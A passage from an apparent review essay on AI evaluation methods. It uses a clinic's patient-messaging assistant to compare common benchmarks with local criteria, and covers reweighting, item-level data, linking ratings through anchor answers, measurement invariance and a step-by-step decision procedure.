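An agent that does fairly well everywhere could then beat one that has a higher average but fails on pumps. The researchers would choose the weights α, β and γ that best predict rankings on new tasks.

Patel and colleagues have not tested this score or settled on the weights. Their main evidence comes from a 149-team competition whose organisers compared public results with results on hidden tasks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 for agents' planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for carrying out the plans (13 teams, interval −0.64 to 0.45). The second result is compatible with no relation or a moderate one. The planning scores were also coarse, since the 20 teams had only eight different public scores between them.

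One of the reviewed studies is more informative about ecological validity. An agent passed 80.6% of tasks when the questions were precise but only 48.6% when they were vague, as an equipment operator's might be. A clinic that tests its assistant on tidy messages should expect a similar drop in real use.

Patel and colleagues would count a correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three kinds of new task as support for their view that rankings don't carry over. This threshold makes their view too easy to support, because if both rankings have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 even when the agents' true ranking is exactly the same on old and new tasks. They should correct for reliability first, or compare the result with the correlation between two random halves of the original benchmark. All the proposed tests also stay within one benchmark, so a good result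 still wouldn't show that the agents prevent breakdowns, as they acknowledge.

### What an imperfect predictor is good for

A benchmark may predict one outcome well even if it predicts another badly. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests, but they also looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one problem. Failing the tests is therefore strong evidence that a maintainer wouldn't merge a patch, even though passing them is only weak evidence that a maintainer would. A programmer could use such tests to discard bad patches before reading the rest. METR says that benchmarks provide some information and that people can use them to compare models.

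The score for one subject may also be a better guide than the whole index. Lee splits Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Kan and colleagues later described the next Astra model as bad at software engineering, even though it came first overall on their benchmark. This is only one example, but the software engineering score would have helped a buyer who wanted a programming assistant more than the overall index.

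Even a moderate correlation can help in choosing a model. If scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.52, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more useful one about 67% of the time. At a correlation of 0.15, as in the example with only top models, this falls to 55%, barely better than chance. Benchmark scores could therefore help the clinic rule out a weak model, but would help little in choosing between the two best.

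## When do local criteria serve better than a common benchmark, and can the two be combined?

The clinic can look up benchmark scores for dozens of language models, but none of those scores come from tests on its own patients' messages. It could build its own test from patients' comments, but that would take weeks and cover only the models it tried. A *common benchmark* is one that evaluators apply in the same form to many systems to compare their scores. *Local criteria* are user-derived criteria for one system in its own setting.

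### What each side gains and gives up

According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark keeps test conditions constant so that evaluators can attribute differences in results to the systems. Two clinics that write their own messages and criteria lose this advantage, but each learns more about its own patients.

| | Common benchmark | Local criteria |
|---|---|---|
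| Relevance | Items may have little to do with the clinic's work | Items are real messages from its patients |
| Coverage | Many subjects, but perhaps nothing on stopping old tablets | One kind of work in detail |
| Legitimacy | Researchers decide what counts as good | Patients and staff decide, though a supplier could pick criteria it already meets |
| Comparability | One scale for hundreds of systems | Only the systems the clinic has tested |
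| Cost | Many users share it | The clinic pays for everything |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can rerun a public benchmark | Outsiders can't see private messages |
| Statistical power | Often enough items to detect small differences | Often only enough to detect large ones |

The clinic has to score about 200 answers from each version of its assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of clear answers. It needs about 900 from each to detect a rise from 80% to 85%. Giving both versions the same messages reduces these numbers. A benchmark with 5,000 items can detect a difference of just over two points, but the difference may be in something that doesn't matter to patients.

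Liao and Xiao (2023) argue in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* that evaluation should start from people's needs. The *socio-technical gap*, a term they take from Mark Ackerman, is the difference between what people need in a particular setting and what a technical system can do. They want evaluations to show how much of this gap a model closes. This requires *context realism*, meaning that the test resembles the situation in which people use the system, and *human requirement realism*, meaning that the measure reflects what those people need.

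Their example is a model that summarises old emails and chats to help someone write the next message. A benchmark of news summaries has little realism of either kind. Having raters score the model's summaries for fluency and coherence captures more of what people need. But raters may be unable to judge whether a summary helps with the next message unless they know when and how someone will use it. A field study with real users would show whether it helps, but would cost much more.

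Liao and Xiao accept evaluation methods that need few resources for some purposes, such as a first academic study of a new algorithm. They think it would be irresponsible for an organisation that releases a system widely to rely on these methods alone. They also recommend checking such methods against more realistic ones. For example, the clinic could interview patients, use the results to correct the nurses' checklist, and then compare the model judge's judgements with the nurses'.

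Liao and Xiao acknowledge that realism can make results harder to generalise, and they leave open how finely to divide a technology's uses. Clinics can share a test if "answering patients' messages" counts as one use, but each needs its own test if every clinic counts as a separate use.

### Scores for local decisions only

*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for local evaluation from Singapore's government technology agency. A team describes its application, and the tool generates test questions from invented users. The team then chooses preset rubrics or writes its own, and people label a sample of the answers. Three model judges score the answers, but the tool counts a judge's scores only if they agree well enough with the human labels.

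Tan and colleagues say the scores support local decisions, not direct comparison between applications. A finance assistant and a personnel assistant might both score 80% for accuracy, but on different questions and with different rubrics and labels. Each team also has to decide whether 80% is acceptable given the risk.

The tool sets a low standard for judges, requiring only a *macro F1* above 0.5. Macro F1 measures how well a judge finds each kind of verdict without false alarms, averaged over the kinds. The judge in the earlier example that missed half of the clinic's unclear answers would have a macro F1 of 0.72, so the tool would accept it. Tan and colleagues encourage teams to choose a threshold that suits their purpose.

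They tested the tool for three weeks with eight people from four teams. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said it made evaluation more efficient. The pilot did not compare the tool with other methods or check whether its scores were correct. Tan and colleagues also warn that labelling many answers is impractical for a team that tests after every small change, so the team may skip it and rely on the judges alone.

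### Rankings can carry over when scores do not

Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and his essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems examine why common benchmarks have worked. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), an interview about the book, Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The essay accepts the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks reward gaming and that results often fail to transfer to the real world, and sets out to explain how the field nonetheless made progress by competing on them.

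Hardt's explanation is that rankings replicate much better than absolute scores. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures of only ten kinds of thing, as on the far bigger ImageNet. Researchers also trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size, and the ranking was the same. Accuracy, by contrast, doesn't carry over even between similar datasets. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* adds that when researchers collected new test images for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

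Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language models. Their developers train them on different data, so a weaker model can rank higher because it has had more training on the kind of task in the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, therefore give every model the same extra training on a benchmark's task before testing it, which makes the rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely. This helps researchers who want to know a model's potential. But the clinic will use a model without training it further, so it should count any earlier training that helps with patients' messages as an advantage.

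Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks, and two weak models join it. Both do badly on the first two tasks but rank between models Q and P on the third.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Q, before | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| P, after | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
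| Q, after | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Q overtakes P although neither has changed. Averaging the scores themselves would prevent this, but then a point on one task must count as much as a point on another. Hardt argues that the problem has no perfect solution, and that more varied tasks necessarily make a ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

Hardt's evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from image classification, whereas Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank language models quite differently. The clinic should therefore trust a ranking only if someone has checked that it holds for similar work. Even a perfectly stable ranking can't show that the top-ranked model is good enough to use.

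### The right choice depends on the decision

Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show whether a change is an improvement, and as a certificate, to show that a system is fit for use. If the benchmark is misleading, developers who use it as a compass usually waste some work, but using it as a certificate harms users who had no part in the test. Koyejo thinks people often defend benchmarks as compasses when critics are objecting to their use as certificates.

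An organisation buying a model needs to know which candidate is best for its own work and whether that candidate is good enough. A clinic, for example, can use common benchmarks to cut thirty candidates to three at almost no cost, then test those three on its own messages.

Local criteria are best for improving one product, because the developer needs to know which answers confuse patients and why. The clinic can accept a rough measure if it can quickly undo a change that turns out badly.

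**Regulating many products.** A regulator has to treat companies alike, and a company that could choose its own criteria might choose ones its product already meets. Koyejo adds that a regulator can't try a product before deciding, as a buyer can, and that companies will optimise for whatever test the rules contain. Regulators therefore need common tests that outsiders can challenge. But Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, point out that benchmarks rarely define what counts as adequate performance for a given policy. A regulator that requires 80% on a benchmark needs separate evidence that 80% is safe enough, for example from a field test in the relevant sector.

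Tracking progress requires the same measure, or carefully linked measures, over several years. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls the trend in its combined index very useful for detecting whether progress has sped up. The index's component scores could rise together because of one general ability or because companies work on every subject separately, so it is less clear what the index measures. A clinic that keeps revising its criteria can't track progress with them unless it rescores old answers.

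### Letting users choose the weights

Some of the conflict between common and local evaluation comes from reporting one total. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on writing, and model B scores 75 and 80. With a share w of the weight on coding, the total is

w × coding + (1 − w) × writing.

| Share of work that is coding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 84 | 76 |

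Equal weights favour B, but a user whose work is 80% coding should choose A. A and B tie when coding makes up 57% of the work. A benchmark that reports results by task type lets each user make this calculation, and the scores remain comparable because everyone starts from the same ones.

The user should also check how certain the difference is. If each task type has 100 items, marked right or wrong, and the models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for A's eight-point lead runs from about −1 to 17 points. With 400 items of each type, it runs from about 4 to 12. Weights should reflect how serious mistakes on each task are, as well as how often the task comes up. If a bad program wastes an hour and a bad paragraph wastes five minutes, coding should get more weight than its share of the tasks.

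Reweighting a benchmark can't make up for tasks it doesn't include. The clinic can give more weight to writing, but if the writing tasks are all essays and advertisements, no choice of weights will show how well a model explains a dose.

### Publishing results for every item

Users could choose models more precisely if they had the results for every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish each item with the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Users can look there for cases like their own.

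Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 patients' messages contains 100 about medicines, while half of the clinic's own messages are about medicines. The clinic can give each medicine item a weight of 5 and each other item a weight of 0.56, so that each group counts for half. This costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 100 items. A common approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted items is

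(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is about 360 here. The clinic should fix the weights before it looks at the models' results, or it could unconsciously choose weights that favour the model it already prefers.

Item-level results also help users find out what a benchmark measures. One part of bAbI tests deduction with questions such as "What is Emily afraid of?", given that Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. When the OpenEval researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, items with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Some models may therefore do well because they tend to name a particular animal.

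One objection is that publishing items makes contamination worse. The researchers reply that evaluators can delay publication or restrict access, and that developers can more easily remove items from training data once they are published. This helps if developers are careful, but one who wanted to cheat could train on the items, although outsiders would have more evidence to detect it. The clinic also has to protect its patients, so it could not publish the original messages, but it could publish invented ones with the same difficulties.

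### A common core with local modules

Several clinics could agree on a core of shared messages and criteria, and each could add its own module. For example, a clinic that can score 200 answers might use 150 shared messages and 50 from its own patients. If about 80% of answers are clear, the standard error is 3.3 points for the core and 5.7 for the module, compared with 2.8 for a single test of 200. The clinic should report the two scores separately, because totals that include different modules aren't comparable.

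A shared template for describing test cases makes it easier to decide what belongs in the core. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) propose a worksheet that records the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. They identified six use cases with 17 experts from American financial services. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to expand these into 107 detailed scenarios in three steps, and people reviewed its work after each step.

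Some of the six use cases, such as supporting call-centre staff, would suit almost any sector, while others, such as reporting suspicious transactions, are specific to finance and a few related fields. The general cases could go into a common core and the specific ones into a module. However, all six concern work inside a company, so they are a poor guide to what customers need. Two scenarios that share a template may also differ in difficulty. Choong and colleagues say it is still an open question how similar scenarios must be for a fair comparison.

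Clinics can also build the core from criteria they already have. Suppose twelve clinics each derive about eight criteria from patients' comments. Two people independently group the 96 criteria by meaning, putting "names the danger signs" with "says what would be an emergency". The clinics write one shared version for each group that includes criteria from most clinics. They then score fifty answers with both the shared version and each clinic's original wording. If the verdicts often differ, the group contains criteria that sound alike but mean different things, as the rules about hashtags did in the study by Shankar and colleagues.

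Choosing criteria by how many clinics use them can exclude the needs of small groups. For example, a clinic for deaf patients might be the only one with the criterion "offers a way to get help without phoning", while the others all use "says whom to phone". The clinics should therefore review each rare criterion before leaving it out of the core. In this case, they could replace both criteria with "gives a way to get help that this patient can use".

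### Finding out whether published scores are comparable

Two organisations can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark because they tested the model differently. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published results and shows what readers need to know to compare them. The system places every score in a hierarchy of benchmark family, collection, benchmark, part and scoring rule. For example, it identifies GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, in a collection by Artificial Analysis. A reader who cares about one type of task can look up the result for the part of the benchmark that covers it.

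The system also flags large differences between reports of the same result and lists the settings that differ. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that such checks are rarely possible, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Of the pairs with several reports, 7.2% showed a difference above the system's 5% threshold. Of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (52%) differed by more than this threshold. These groups are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the data, so the true rate of disagreement could be quite different.

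In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the answer. Evaluation Cards show which settings are missing but can't supply them. The threshold for a flag is also the same for every benchmark, whatever its size. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two answers change the score by almost seven points, so some flags will be due to chance alone.

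### Linking two clinics' scores with shared answers

Clinics that have used different raters can still compare their scores if they share *anchor items*. These are items or outputs that people score in several settings so that evaluators can link the scales.

Suppose clinics X and Y both rate answers for clarity from 1 to 5. One system scores 3.9 at Y, and a rival scores 3.5 at X. The nurses at both clinics also rate the same 30 answers. X's nurses give these answers 3.2 on average and Y's nurses give them 3.8, so Y's nurses are more lenient by 0.6 points. On X's scale, the system's score is

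3.9 − (3.8 − 3.2) = 3.3,

which is below the rival's 3.5. The system that seemed better by 0.4 points is now worse by 0.2.

The correction is uncertain. If the gap between the clinics' ratings of an answer has a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval for the corrected score is 3.0 to 3.6 with 30 shared answers and 3.1 to 3.5 with 120. With 30, the system could still be as good as the rival. These intervals don't include the uncertainty in the original scores of 3.9 and 3.5, or the effect of using different nurses.

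The correction also doesn't account for differences between the clinics' messages. The 3.3 is an estimate of the score X's nurses would give the answers that the system wrote for Y's patients. If X's patients ask harder questions, the system would score below 3.3 there. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links tests by having the same language models answer all the items. The clinics could do the same by having three models answer messages at both places. The gap between the models' average scores at X and at Y would reflect both the nurses' leniency and the difficulty of the messages. Adjusting the system's score by this gap works only if its score would fall by about as much as the three models' scores do from Y to X.

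One bad anchor can distort the comparison. Suppose the clinics use ten shared answers, and Y's nurses rate one of them three points too high because they received a different version of the text. This raises the average gap by 0.3 points, so the other nine answers appear to have been rated too low at Y. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes procedures that start with a provisional set of anchors, remove suspicious ones, and repeat the analysis until the set no longer changes. A short list of well-chosen anchors includes fewer bad ones but links the clinics' ratings less precisely.

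Evaluators can test such a procedure on simulated data before relying on it. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) simulated prompts, some of which worked differently in different languages, and counted how many of these ended up among the 40 anchors its method chose. The simulations included a worst case in which all the faulty prompts were biased in the same direction, so their errors didn't cancel out.

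### When "clear" means different things

Subtracting 0.6 makes sense only if Y's nurses are equally lenient about all kinds of answers. Suppose half of a larger set of 120 shared answers are short and half are detailed. X's nurses take clarity to mean getting to the point, while Y's nurses take it to mean explaining everything.

| Shared answers | Clinic X | Clinic Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
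| Detailed | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| All | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The overall averages are unchanged. But if the system at Y writes detailed answers, its score of 3.9 corresponds to about 2.5 at X, and if it writes short answers, its score corresponds to about 4.1. The rival's 3.5 lies between these, so the usual correction of 0.6 could make either system look better than it is.

The clinics therefore need evidence of *measurement invariance*, the condition that a measure works in the same way in different groups or settings. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a definition by Meredith, which says in this case that

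F(S | θ, g) = F(S | θ).

Here S is an answer's score, θ is its true clarity, g is the clinic that rated it, and F is the distribution of scores. The condition means that if we knew how clear an answer really was, knowing which clinic rated it wouldn't help us predict its score. Two clinics violate this strict condition even if they differ only in leniency. Weaker forms of invariance allow a difference in leniency, provided that scores respond to clarity in the same way at both clinics. Anchors can then correct for the difference.

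To test this, the clinics should:

1. Choose shared answers that differ in length, detail, subject and quality.
2. Have several nurses at each clinic rate every answer, one criterion at a time, without seeing the other clinic's scores.
3. Calculate the gap between the clinics for each kind of answer and each criterion, and check whether the gaps differ by more than chance.
4. Ask the nurses to explain their ratings of the answers with the largest gaps.

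In the example, the gap is 1.6 points larger for detailed answers than for short ones. With 60 answers of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.9 within each, the standard error of this difference is 0.16, so chance in the choice of answers can't explain it. Using several nurses matters because two with unusual tastes could produce the same pattern. A non-significant result from a small test wouldn't establish invariance, so the clinics should decide in advance how large a difference they can tolerate.

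Using the same answers at both clinics avoids a problem with multilingual benchmarks. The usual tests detect *differential item functioning*, where an item works differently for two groups of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that these tests require matching the groups on ability, which is hard to define when language affects how well models perform. X's and Y's nurses read identical texts, so the texts can't differ in quality. If one clinic used translations, a gap between the clinics could come from the translation as well as from the nurses.

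If the test fails, the clinics can still compare their systems on criteria that work the same way across clinics, such as "states every dose", and let each clinic judge "explains enough" for itself. Statisticians call this *partial invariance*. The nurses at X and Y may both be right about their own patients. If so, training them to give the same ratings would make the scores more comparable but less valid.

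### A decision procedure

An evaluator can take the following steps in order and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough for the decision.

1. **State the decision and what a mistake would cost.** The evidence is a list of the options, the people a mistake would harm, and how easily the organisation could reverse it. A two-year contract needs more evidence than a change the clinic can undo tomorrow.
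2. **Decide whether you need a ranking or a minimum level.** A minimum level needs a justification. The clinic could use the share of instructions that patients understand when nurses write the answers.
3. **Look for a common benchmark that covers the work.** Read its definition and about thirty random items, and check that the evaluators tested all the models under the same conditions. If you intend to rely on its ranking, look for evidence that the ranking carries over to similar tasks.
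4. **Reweight the results and make a shortlist.** This requires scores by task type or item, a count of the tasks in a typical month, and intervals for the differences. If one model is far ahead and the decision is easy to reverse, you can stop here.
5. **Test the shortlist with local criteria if the benchmark leaves out something important or you need a minimum level.** The evidence is a random sample of real cases that is large enough to detect a difference that matters, criteria that hold up on new comments from users, and a judge whose verdicts people have checked. A regulator would add the same module to the common test for every company in a sector.
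6. **Link the scales before comparing results from different places.** You need shared answers or shared systems, an interval for the correction, and a test of whether the gap is the same for different kinds of answers. If it isn't, compare only the criteria that pass the test.
7. **Check the choice in real use.** Choose an outcome beforehand, such as whether patients can repeat their instructions correctly, and measure it after the change. Repeat the local test when the supplier replaces the model or a different group of patients starts using the assistant.
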